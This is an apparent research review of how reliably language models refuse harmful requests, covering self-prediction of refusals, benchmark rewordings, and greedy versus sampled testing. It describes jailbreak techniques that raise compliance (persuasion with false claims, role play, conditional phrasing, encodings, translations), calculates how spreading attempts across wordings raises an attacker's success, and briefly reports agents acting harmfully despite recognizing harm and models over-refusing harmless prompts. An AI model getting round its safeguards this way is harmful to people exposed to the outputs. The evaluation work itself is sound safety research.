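A guesser would do even better knowing how harmful each request looks. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. Gondil does not specify which model these rates are for, but they fit Sonnet 4's totals if it refused nearly everything at the highest harm level and almost nothing at the two lowest. Predicting refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest would then be right about 93% of the time, the same accuracy as Sonnet 4's predictions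 of its own behavior.

Sonnet 4 and the simple rule would make different errors, however. Sonnet 4 had its highest error rate on likely harmful wordings, where it was wrong 20.7% of the time, but the simple rule would be wrong on about 43% of them. Sonnet 4's predictions evidently drew on some information about individual requests beyond their harm level. It lost that advantage on borderline requests, where it was wrong 9.0% of the time. In 60 of those 63 errors, it predicted a refusal that did not occur.

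Gondil suggests that models recognize likely harmful requests as harmful but need a stronger reason to refuse than they predict. A model's harm rating was the best predictor of its errors, though the correlation was only 0.27. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing in models with publicly released weights. When the models had correctly identified a harm, they still gave guidance in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. A model that predicted refusal whenever it saw harm would therefore be wrong in most of the surveillance cases but few of the trafficking cases.

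The mix of requests also helps explain why predictions beat stated rules. Each topic here runs from harmless questions to clearly harmful ones, so a rule such as "I always refuse" for every topic would have matched only about 26% of Sonnet 4's answers. A prediction made for each request can differ between the harmless and harmful ones. The two studies also used different models, and the paraphrases here are plain rewordings, while Mittal included translated and encoded requests. Because of these differences, the gap between the studies' scores doesn't measure the effect of asking about concrete requests.

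### Requests with mixed answers

Accuracy was lower on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. The two Claude models predicted 75% to 79% of these responses correctly, and GPT-5.2 predicted 66% to 69%. All three models were at least 93.8% accurate on requests they responded to consistently.

Much of this fall is unavoidable. With three answers per request, a mixed result always splits two to one, so a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about 67%. The Claude models did better, which suggests that they could partly tell which wording would change their answer, but the evidence is weak because each had only 32 to 38 mixed requests.

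Gondil also reports that d' falls by 40% to 75% near the boundary, with GPT-5.2 going from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. The 1.78 doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes requests it will refuse from those it will answer, because a group of requests that it always answered contains no refusals and so has no hit rate. The study's correction for extreme values adds half a hit and one refusal, which sets the hit rate to 0.5. d' then depends only on the false-alarm rate, and GPT-5.2's rate of 3.6% in this group gives almost exactly 1.78.

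Another claim is that requests are rarely ambiguous, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Three answers can only produce rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so even a request that a model refuses half the time could not have a measured rate in that range. Such a request would also have a 25% chance of getting three matching answers and being counted as consistent. With only one answer per wording, the design also can't separate the effect of a paraphrase from chance variation between samples.

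### Errors made with high confidence

GPT-5.2 gave 87% of its predictions a confidence of 5, the top of the scale, and about 80% of its errors came at that rating, so its confidence did little to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Sonnet 4.5's ratings were more useful. It was right 98.3% of the time at confidence 5, while about one in five of its lower-confidence predictions were wrong. Gondil proposes sending those lower-confidence cases to a human reviewer.

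The same procedure would backfire with Llama because it would send a reviewer the predictions that least needed checking. The published figures imply that about 94% of Llama's less confident predictions were right, compared with 76.3% of its most confident ones.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, calculated over groups of predictions with similar confidence and weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The scores were 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama.

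### What counted as a refusal

The ranking of the models depends on how the study treats partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another. A language model sorted every answer into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main results count both full and partial refusals as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changed (80.0% to 79.7%).

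A fall of 32 points means that at least 289 of GPT-5.2's 900 answers were partial refusals, or about four-fifths of the answers previously counted as refusals. The prediction question is only "Will you refuse to answer this request?" If a model would decline half of a request, either yes or no is a reasonable answer. The measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the model and the classifier treat partial refusals the same way. According to the paper, its main findings hold under both definitions, but the comparison between GPT-5.2 and Llama clearly does not hold.

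Gondil spot-checked the classifier on 100 answers and reports full agreement on clearly safe requests, but gives no figure for the boundary cases, where accuracy matters most. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Sonnet 4.5's interval of 94.4% to 96.9% is what 900 independent predictions would give, but the wordings come from only 300 requests.

### Other tests of self-prediction

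An earlier test with a similar design gave much worse results. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to predict whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, then gave them the requests in a separate session. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, as it did in Mittal's audit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

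Random guesses would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score that low. Ezra and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors and had each model judge whether its own response had answered the request. Both choices could have lowered the scores. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then giving what they judged to be an answer. Llama and Sonnet 4 erred in the same direction in Gondil's study, so the two tests' results differ more in how often the models erred than in how they erred.

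Zeng and colleagues also found that models had limited ability to predict their own behavior, over a wider range of questions. They asked 18 models to predict, for example, whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, in mathematics, programming, safety and fairness. On a scale where 0 matches the dummy predictor and 1 is the maximum, the best overall score was 0.147. In one safety example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse. It chose a warning to assume malicious intent, which produced no refusals in five samples, while an instruction about formatting produced one. One refusal in five is weak evidence that the formatting instruction was the correct answer, but the model was wrong to expect the warning to have the most effect.

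A model may predict its own refusals accurately without self-knowledge. Gondil interprets high sensitivity as a sign that models can consult their own learned safety boundaries, but did not have any model predict another's refusals. Zeng and colleagues compared models' predictions of themselves with their predictions of other models and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. A stronger model could predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicted itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average measured behavior of other models predicted a model's behavior with a correlation of 0.53, more than twice that of the model's own best predictions.

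This also weakens Gondil's conclusion that newer models are gaining better access to their own policies, which is based on the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Blandfort and Pawar tested later models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and detected no improvement in self-reports over smaller models. Sonnet 4.5 could equally have improved because it has a better general sense of what assistants refuse. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that common training methods never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

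Studies of models deliberately trained towards harmful behavior give mixed results on whether the models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1 models, some of them trained on bad answers and then retrained on good ones. The versions that behaved more harmfully generally rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that three of six retrained versions of a Qwen model always chose the description of a well-behaved AI as their own, although at least one of ten answers was harmful for 65% to 97% of questions.

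Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to predict, before writing an answer, how harmful a judge would find it. Every model overestimated the harm of answers that turned out harmless and underestimated the harm of harmful ones. Their estimates improved only modestly when they were shown the finished answer, so part of the error came from misjudging harm rather than from failing to foresee the answer.

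Agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, often take actions they have correctly judged to be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a model that recognized an attack as harmful and out of scope more often as researchers edited its context, but attacked just as frequently. General promises to follow rules are even less informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run but broke them in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, so the promises couldn't be used to predict which runs would fail.

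Agents' answers about one concrete step partly predict what they will do. *SEAM* (2026) showed agents the screen on which they would have to act and asked whether to stop or proceed with a harmful task. Across five model configurations, agents went ahead in 16% to 68% of runs in which they had answered "stop", compared with 75% to 95% of runs in which they had answered "proceed".

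## The same request in other words

Gondil's paraphrases stayed close to the original requests, yet each of the two Claude models refused some wordings and answered others for more than a tenth of the 300 requests. *SORRY-Bench* changes the wording much more. Mittal's audit, which used one greedy answer per request, found refusal rates 19 to 52 points lower on these rewordings. Some of them barely change the meaning, but others add false claims or put the request into code, so refusals can fall for several reasons.

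### How a rephrased test set is built

The results below come from the published paper by Xie and colleagues, which has 440 plain requests and 8,800 rephrasings, slightly fewer than the version Mittal used. Every plain request is a command with a clear unsafe aim. The researchers left out requests that a model could answer harmlessly, because a helpful answer to one would be hard to label.

They then changed each command in 20 ways:

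- Six changes of style turn it into a question, slang, an uncommon dialect, technical language, role play or misspelled text.
- Five forms of persuasion add an argument, cite evidence, invoke an authority or an expert, or misrepresent the facts.
- Five translations put it into Chinese, French, Malayalam, Marathi or Tamil.
- Four codes replace its letters with other symbols.

GPT-4 wrote the restyled and persuasive versions of the requests, and Google Translate produced the translations. For coded requests, the prompt included an explanation of the code. The researchers decoded the answers or translated them back into English before judging them. The judge compared each answer with the original command, not the rewording, so it should record a refusal if the rewording softened the request and the model answered only the softened version.

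The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, for eight models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered each wording once, at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

| Kind of change | Average over eight models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Role play | +11 | −4 to +30 |
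| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion (five forms) | +38 | 0 to +67 |
| Chinese and French | +6 | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil | +4 | −58 to +60 |
| Codes (four) | −33 | −68 to +16 |

Persuasion had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain commands and 95% of the versions that misrepresented the facts. Persuasion raised compliance least in Mistral-7b and OpenChat, which already complied with about two thirds of the plain commands, so their rates had less room to rise. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models, but by much less.

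### Whether the model still understands

Mistral-7b complied with 67% of the plain commands and almost none of the coded ones. Most of the models couldn't follow the codes, and their nonsense answers counted as refusals, so the drop was not due to greater caution. GPT-4o was better at following complex instructions, and its compliance rose by 12 and 16 points for two of the four codes.

Compliance rose by an average of 4 points for Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil, but the models split in a similar way. It fell by 20 to 58 points for Vicuna, Mistral-7b and OpenChat, which handle these languages poorly. It rose by 20 to 60 points for GPT-3.5, the two Llama-3 models and Gemma, which understood the requests but refused them less often than in English. GPT-4o stayed within 4 points of its English rate, so a model can understand a less common language and still refuse about as often as it does in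 English.

For a rephrased request, the compliance probability can be split into two factors:

p = (chance that the model understands the request) × (chance that it complies once it has understood)

Suppose one model understands 10% of coded requests and complies with 90% of those. Another understands 90% and complies with 10% of those. Both have p = 0.09, so they would have the same refusal rate in a test. If the developer of the first model improved its understanding to 90% and changed nothing else, p would rise to 0.81. A tester can separate the two factors by sending harmless requests in the same code and counting how many get a usable answer.

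### Whether the request stays the same

Encoding a request preserves its meaning exactly for anyone who can decode it, and a good translation or a few misspellings change it very little. Persuasion adds new content, such as a claim about who is asking or why. If the rule for answering depends on those facts, the claim can properly change the answer. When persuasion raises compliance, part of the problem is that the model accepts claims it can't check, which is different from reacting to the choice of words.

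Rephrasing a request can change what it asks for. Role play can turn a request for help into a request for a story, and a question may invite an explanation where a command asks for a finished text. Comparing the answer with the original command reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge has to notice every answer that looks helpful but doesn't meet the original request. Xie and colleagues found that persuasive prompts sometimes produced lists of this kind.

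### Ordinary and adversarial prompts in 2026

The eight models in *SORRY-Bench* are now old. Maple, Yucel and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer ones for MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). They sent 264 requests to eight models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They sent the same requests again after applying eleven known attacks, with the same decoding settings. The published rates imply that each model answered each ordinary request once.

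Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for ordinary requests to 18.65% for attacks. Role play and templates were the most effective kind of attack, with 35.7% unsafe answers, followed by wrapping the request in a structured format, with 32.8%. Codes, small changes to the text and direct instructions to ignore the rules produced 12.0% to 14.9% unsafe answers, little more than ordinary requests. As in *SORRY-Bench*, reframing the request had more effect than changing its spelling or symbols.

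Almost all of the rise came from the three smallest models, whose average gap was about 21 points. The five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests or gave answers that the judge couldn't read. In an earlier release of the benchmark, with different prompts and attacks, MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack than on ordinary prompts.

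The judge's errors make the size of the gap uncertain. People labeled 859 answers to attack prompts as safe or unsafe. The judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. The 37.9% rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, since the judge flagged only 18.65% of all answers to attack prompts. The labeled answers were probably harder to grade than most, and the actual error rate in each condition is unknown. If the judge wrongly flags safe answers more often for attack prompts than for plain requests, part of the 7.57-point gap comes from grading errors.

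Maple and colleagues left out closed models, partly because providers' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, does cover four leading models and found more than a hundredfold difference in the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards. That cost measures a determined attacker's effort, so it doesn't show how ordinary rewording affects refusals.

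### Grammatical form

Changing a request's grammar adds no false claims and needs no decoding, so it tests more cleanly whether refusal depends on form. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, took 100 harmful commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms. Four were questions, one each in the present, past and future tense and one in the passive voice. The others were a statement, a conditional (a hypothetical "if" sentence) and a version that replaces verbs with abstract nouns.

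They sampled ten answers to each wording from each of 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the developer's recommended settings where these existed. An answer counted as compliance only if it was also harmful. For every model, the conditional wording most often produced at least one compliant answer in ten. Its rate exceeded that for commands by 15 points in the most stable model, Tulu-3 70B, and by 71 points in the least stable, Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably better, and in three families the larger of the two models had the wider gap.

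The any-of-ten rate can magnify a modest change in the probability that a model complies on a single try. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the any-of-ten rate rises from 9.6% to 65%. Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied in detail, had a gap of 60 points on the any-of-ten measure and 24 points with one greedy answer per request. Under greedy decoding, it complied with none of the commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals.

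Questions therefore raised compliance for this model, although they slightly lowered it on average in *SORRY-Bench*. Most of that drop came from Vicuna, Mistral-7b and OpenChat, which refused relatively few plain commands. Compliance in the other five models rose or fell by at most 2 points. The two studies used different requests and models, and neither establishes how questions affect compliance in general.

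Klerings and colleagues next tested whether the models fail to detect harm when the grammar changes. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, then applied it to the other grammatical forms. The classifier was about 70% accurate on every form, including held-out commands. Information about harm seems to survive the change of grammar, though 70% is modest when guessing would get 50%.

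They also found an internal feature in Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the harmful non-command wordings it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features had the same effect on only 18%. When they weakened the feature on harmful commands, the model gave harmful help in just 8% of cases, so its refusals don't depend on the command form alone. The three models they checked hardly ever refused commands with no hint of harm. Refusal in Gemma-2 2B thus appears to depend on both signs of harm and the command form, and signs of harm sometimes aren't enough when the command signal is weak.

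The training data is a likely source. Klerings and colleagues classified prompts from the sets used to train Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3 as assistants, and found that 59% to 87% ended in a command instead of a question. To test this explanation, they trained Llama-3.1-8B three times: once with no safety examples, once with safety examples written as commands, and once with safety examples in mixed forms.

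| Safety examples in training | Any-of-ten rate, commands | Any-of-ten rate, conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 8% |

Training on commands taught the model to refuse commands but had little effect on how it responded to conditionals. Training on mixed forms closed most of that gap. Compliance with conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, which the paper describes as a fall in the worst case. However, commands became the worst case after mixed training, at 23%, so someone free to choose the form would succeed on at least 23% of requests.

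The model trained without any safety examples already had a gap of 52 points between commands and conditionals, which narrowly taught refusals can't have caused. The rewriting may also have changed the substance of some requests. For example, a model can give a general explanation in answer to a hypothetical question about what someone would do, when the original command was for a finished text. Klerings and colleagues checked samples of the rewordings for correct grammar and form, but having a person compare the aims of the two requests in each pair would have given better evidence that only the grammar had changed.

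### Harmless requests

If refusal depends partly on form, wording should also affect requests that a model ought to answer. Klerings and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Gemma-2 2B refused 25 of them when phrased as commands and 8 when phrased as conditionals, so at least 17 requests got a different result from a rewording that was meant to change only the grammar.

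Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a larger set for this purpose, *ParaGuard*, in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 seed prompts from collections of harmless requests that models tend to refuse and generated five paraphrases of each, changing vocabulary and formality, softening or hardening key words, and rewriting sentences. Filters removed paraphrases that were too far from the seed in meaning or too close to it in spelling, leaving 10,724 prompts to give the models.

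Nine models answered each prompt once at temperature 0, with a fixed safety instruction, and a program searched the answers for refusal phrases. The two Llama 2 models refused 59% and 62% of the prompts. The other seven refused between 1.9% and 8.2%.

For each refusal, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and those five prompts, using the model's representations of the words, the probabilities it gave them and its overall uncertainty. The "confusion rate" is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, about 4.7%, but their confusion rates were 41% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is much less consistent.

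That contrast partly reflects the choice of threshold. The average scores differed only slightly, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, but the threshold of 0.75 lies near the middle of Mistral's scores and far above most of Qwen's. The score also rises as the prompts become less similar for the model, so the clearest contradiction, a refused prompt paired with an almost identical accepted prompt, would get a low score.

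A direct measure would be the share of seeds for which a model refused some wordings and accepted others. This is a flip rate calculated across wordings instead of repeated answers, and it requires no threshold or access to the model's internal workings.

They also found that refusals of low-risk paraphrases are more often inconsistent with the acceptance of nearby prompts than refusals of risky-looking ones are. The published percentages for Mistral 7B imply very small groups. Among refused paraphrases close in meaning to the seed, confusion scores were high for 19 of 32 with low risk and similar wording, 3 of 11 with low risk and different wording, and 5 of 18 with high risk and different wording. Shared vocabulary explains this pattern better than risk does.

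Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the request. The filter for meaning accepted a similarity of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the comparison model's representation, and two prompts on the same topic can score that high even if their aims differ. A harsher key word can also make the request itself more dangerous. *ParaGuard* documents that models refuse many prompts meant to be harmless, but Gemma-2's refusals of 25 commands and 8 conditionals are clearer evidence that form alone can affect whether a model refuses.

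### The arithmetic of many wordings

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try several wordings. Suppose a request has five wordings with compliance probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2. A test that samples one answer to each and averages over many runs would find 4.6% compliance, or a refusal rate of 95.4%.

The chance that all five answers are refusals is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.775, so trying each wording once gets at least one compliant answer 22.5% of the time. With ten tries of each wording, the chance that all 50 answers are refusals is 0.775 to the tenth power, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one compliant answer is 92%.

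With a budget of only ten tries, the result depends on how the person spreads them:

| Use of ten tries | Chance of at least one compliance |
|---|---|
| All on a wording with p = 0.001 | 1% |
| All on one wording chosen at random | 24% |
| Two on each wording | 40% |
| All on the wording with p = 0.2 | 89% |

A person who doesn't know which wording works best does better by trying several than by repeating one. A test that repeats only the original wording can miss nearly all of this risk if that wording has p = 0.001.

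These figures again assume that attempts are independent, meaning that a refusal of one wording doesn't change the chance of compliance with the next. The assumption fails if the attempts share a conversation, since the earlier refusals are then in the model's context, or if the provider notices the attempts and blocks the account. It also fails under greedy decoding, where only a new wording can produce a different response.

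The average gives a better estimate here than in the test of 100 requests, because all the tries are for the same request. Applying 4.6% to all 50 tries gives a success rate of 91%, slightly below the true 92%.

Most of the risk comes from the wording at p = 0.2. Ten tries of each of the five wordings have a 92% chance of at least one success, but without that wording the chance falls to 28%. A test set with 8 or 20 fixed kinds of rewording may not include the wording that works best on a particular model, so its any-of-k rate can be well below what a person who tries more wordings would achieve.

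## One greedy answer compared with many samples

Two studies measured how much a refusal test misses when it takes only one greedy answer per request, and they reached different conclusions. Scholten and colleagues found that sampled answers were more toxic on average than greedy ones. Xie and colleagues switched SORRY-Bench from sampling to greedy decoding and found that its overall rates barely changed. All the models in the two comparisons date from 2023 or 2024.

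### 1,024 answers to one request

Scholten and colleagues tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on requests from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. For each model they show detailed results for one request, with one greedy answer and 1,024 sampled answers of up to 128 tokens. They scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognize harmful answers. An answer's toxicity score is the probability the classifier assigns to it being harmful.

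For all three models, the sampled answers scored higher on average than the greedy answer. The paper plots these scores but doesn't print the averages, so it's better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

For each of the 100 requests, the researchers also calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next sampled answer would be harmful. They conclude from these limits that none of the models is robust under sampling, although greedy decoding generally made them look robust. But the limit is never zero, and with 1,024 answers and the researchers' 99% confidence level, it is 0.45% even if every answer is harmless. A limit is evidence against robustness only when it is well above 0.45%, which happens when some of the sampled answers are harmful.

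One of their experiments tested a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them. But across 1,024 sampled answers per question, the upper limit on its chance of answering correctly was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A limit that high requires roughly 80 correct answers, so the model still revealed the information fairly often.

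In another of the paper's experiments, which used facts about invented authors, sampling did not always give a worse average score than greedy decoding. For two methods of removing the facts, the average score of the sampled answers matched the greedy score, although individual answers varied considerably.

### SORRY-Bench at temperature 0

Xie and colleagues normally sample one answer per request at temperature 0.7. To check whether this affected their results, they retested six models at temperature 0 on the same 440 plain requests. They used a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained on human labels to judge whether each answer complied.

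| Model | Compliance, one sampled answer (temperature 0.7) | Compliance, one greedy answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama-3-70b | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma-7b | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna-7b | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral-7b | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

The average change was less than one point, and four of the six models complied slightly more often under greedy decoding. The paper calls the effect not significant but reports no statistical test. Vicuna's rate changed by 5 points, or about 22 requests. At Vicuna's sampled rate, the standard error for a single run of 440 answers is at most 2.2 points, so 5 points is more than chance would usually produce. But this is the largest of six changes, and the largest of several is more likely to be big by chance. The paper also gives Vicuna's sampled rate as 35% in its comparison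 of rewordings, which would make the change only 2 points.

Xie and colleagues also ran the sampled test three times on each of 26 models with publicly available weights, and the overall rates varied little between runs. One sampled run therefore gives a fairly stable rate for the whole benchmark, but it is a much less reliable guide to individual requests. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of complying with each of 100 of the 440 requests and always gives the same result for the rest. Its overall rate in a single run would typically be within about 1.1 percentage points of its average, but over three runs about 75 of those 100 requests would get both a refusal and a compliant answer.

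### How both results can be true

Vicuna-7B v1.5 appears in both studies. On the JailbreakBench request, its sampled answers were more toxic on average than its greedy answer, but on SORRY-Bench it complied more often with greedy decoding than with sampling. Since the model is the same, the opposite results must come from differences in the requests, the scoring or the decoding settings.

The choice of request can determine whether sampling gives a higher or lower score than the greedy answer. If the greedy answer scores 0.01, the sampled average can be at most 0.01 lower but up to 0.99 higher. A request that the model firmly refuses will therefore tend to look worse under sampling. Scholten and colleagues don't explain how they chose the requests for their detailed results.

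A full benchmark also includes requests that models usually grant, and for these greedy decoding tends to understate refusal instead. SORRY-Bench has many such requests. Across 56 models, average compliance was 74% to 80% for legal advice and for promoting religious or ethical beliefs, but 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children.

The two effects can cancel out, leaving the average compliance rate almost unchanged even when repeated tries carry a large risk. In an invented example, a model under greedy decoding complies with 101 of the 440 requests (23%) and refuses 339. Under sampling, it complies with a probability of 0.05 for each request it had refused and 0.79 for each request it had complied with. One sampled answer per request then gives about 17 new compliances and 21 new refusals, so the overall rate is 22%. Llama-3-8b has the same two rates in the table.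 But with ten sampled answers per request, the invented model would comply at least once with about 54% of the requests.

The studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted answers that complied, while Scholten and colleagues averaged a classifier's harmfulness scores. The same average can describe very different risks. If 1,000 answers score 0.01 and 24 score 0.95, the average is 0.032. It is also 0.032 if all 1,024 answers score 0.032, but then the classifier rates every answer as almost certainly harmless. A greedy answer with a score of 0.001 would be below the sampled average in both cases.

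The judges also differed in quality, at least by one measure. When Xie and colleagues compared labeling methods with human judgments, the HarmBench classifier reached an agreement of 52.5, compared with 81 for their own judge. The comparison favors their judge, which they trained on labels made with the same definition of compliance, but it's still a reason to be careful with small differences in toxicity.

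Temperature may account for more of the disagreement. In the simple case where one token decides the outcome, a 2% probability of compliance at temperature 1 falls to about 0.4% at temperature 0.7. Comparing temperatures 0 and 0.7 would therefore miss most of the low-probability compliance that appears at temperature 1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that higher temperatures can produce more unsafe answers and recommend testing a range of settings, which they lacked the resources to do. Larsen's study of 876 requests, covered in the next section, measures compliance at several temperatures.

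The studies also differed in which tokens they sampled from. Xie and colleagues sampled from all tokens, while Scholten and colleagues used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a chosen total, in this case 0.9. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.92, top-p sampling always picks it, whereas sampling from all tokens would pick something else 8% of the time. Top-p sampling should have brought the sampled answers closer to the greedy one, so it can't explain why Scholten and colleagues found the larger effect.

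Neither study includes figures that show how much each of these factors contributed. To find out, a tester would need the greedy answer's label for every request in a benchmark and the share of sampled answers to that request that complied. The tester could then add up the gains and losses. Without those figures, the idea that the risks cancel out on SORRY-Bench is plausible but untested.

It is also unclear why the four models that refused most requests complied slightly more under greedy decoding. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which should make them more likely under greedy decoding. Some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, particularly the one-point changes for the two Llama models.

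### What repeated sampling can rule out

Sampling has the advantage that it can put an upper limit on how likely a harmful answer is, whichever study is right about averages.

After n independent harmless answers, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of such a run, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 harmless answers. This approximation is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% instead of 26% after ten answers.

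One harmful answer in 1,000 raises the limit to about 0.47%, and five raise it to about 1.05%.

Even with a limit of 0.3%, a user who keeps trying could get a harmful answer. If p is exactly at the limit, another 1,000 tries have a 95% chance of producing at least one, by the definition of the limit. Ruling out rarer harmful answers takes more samples, such as the ten thousand per request in a study covered below.

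If a tester sets a separate 95% limit for each of 100 requests, up to five of the limits could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all 100 hold at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, which allows 0.05% for each. With 1,000 harmless answers to each request, this raises each limit from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

Scholten and colleagues have a second method for judges that give a score instead of a yes or no. The tester takes the share of answers that score above some threshold and adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of answers and α is the permitted chance of error. The result is an upper limit on the true share. With 1,000 answers and α = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so if no answer scores above the threshold, the limit is 3.9%. That is about thirteen times the limit from a simple count, and getting it down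 to 0.3% would take about 166,000 answers. But the limit holds for every threshold at once, so the tester may pick one after seeing the scores.

One greedy answer puts no upper limit on p, the probability of compliance, because the most likely opening word can lead to a refusal even when compliance is far more likely overall. If one refusing opening has a probability of 2% and 98 compliant openings have 1% each, greedy decoding refuses although p is 0.98. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the greedy answer alone can't rule it out. Repeating the greedy answer a thousand times doesn't help, because the identical refusals all come from one choice, and putting n = 1,000 into the formula would give a meaningless limit of 0.3%.

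These limits apply to one exact wording at one set of decoding settings, and they assume that the judge recognizes every harmful answer.

### Arguments for and against greedy tests

The usual argument for greedy decoding is that other people can repeat the test and get the same result. A developer comparing two versions of a model on the same requests also knows that a changed answer comes from the change in the model, not a random draw. Xie and colleagues report that an early version of the MLCommons safety benchmark used a temperature of 0.01 for this reason. Its creators acknowledged that the models might give more unsafe answers at a higher temperature.

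In practice, greedy answers are not perfectly repeatable. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total very slightly. A commercial service processes many users' prompts together, and the mix of prompts can affect the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the answer. But if two tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

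Operators can prevent most of this variation by fixing the order of calculation, but the service then runs more slowly. Setting a seed may not be enough, since Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to return the same response for a fixed seed (*Content generation parameters*). Repeating greedy answers also can't replace sampling, because the differences between them come from rounding errors at near-ties and don't reflect how likely the model is to comply.

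A language model used as a judge adds its own variation. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program set no temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. For borderline items, the judge's pass or fail verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Verdicts changed less at temperature 0, but those on one or two of seven borderline items still varied. A greedy test can therefore produce different refusal rates even if the tested model's answers stay the same.

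Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical text from a stable distribution of results. By the second standard, a sampled test is repeatable if another tester who draws new answers finds about the same refusal rate. The three sampled runs on SORRY-Bench met this standard for the overall rate. Identical text is still more useful for finding a fault in a test program, but measuring a refusal rate doesn't require it.

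The other common argument for greedy testing is that it saves time and money. Drawing 1,024 answers to each of the 440 plain requests in SORRY-Bench would produce about 450,000 answers per model, and a judge model would have to label each one. Xie and colleagues report that their small judge labels a set of 440 answers in about 11 seconds, while GPT-4o can cost $3 per set. Labeling 1,024 sets would take about three hours with the small judge or could cost about $3,000 with GPT-4o.

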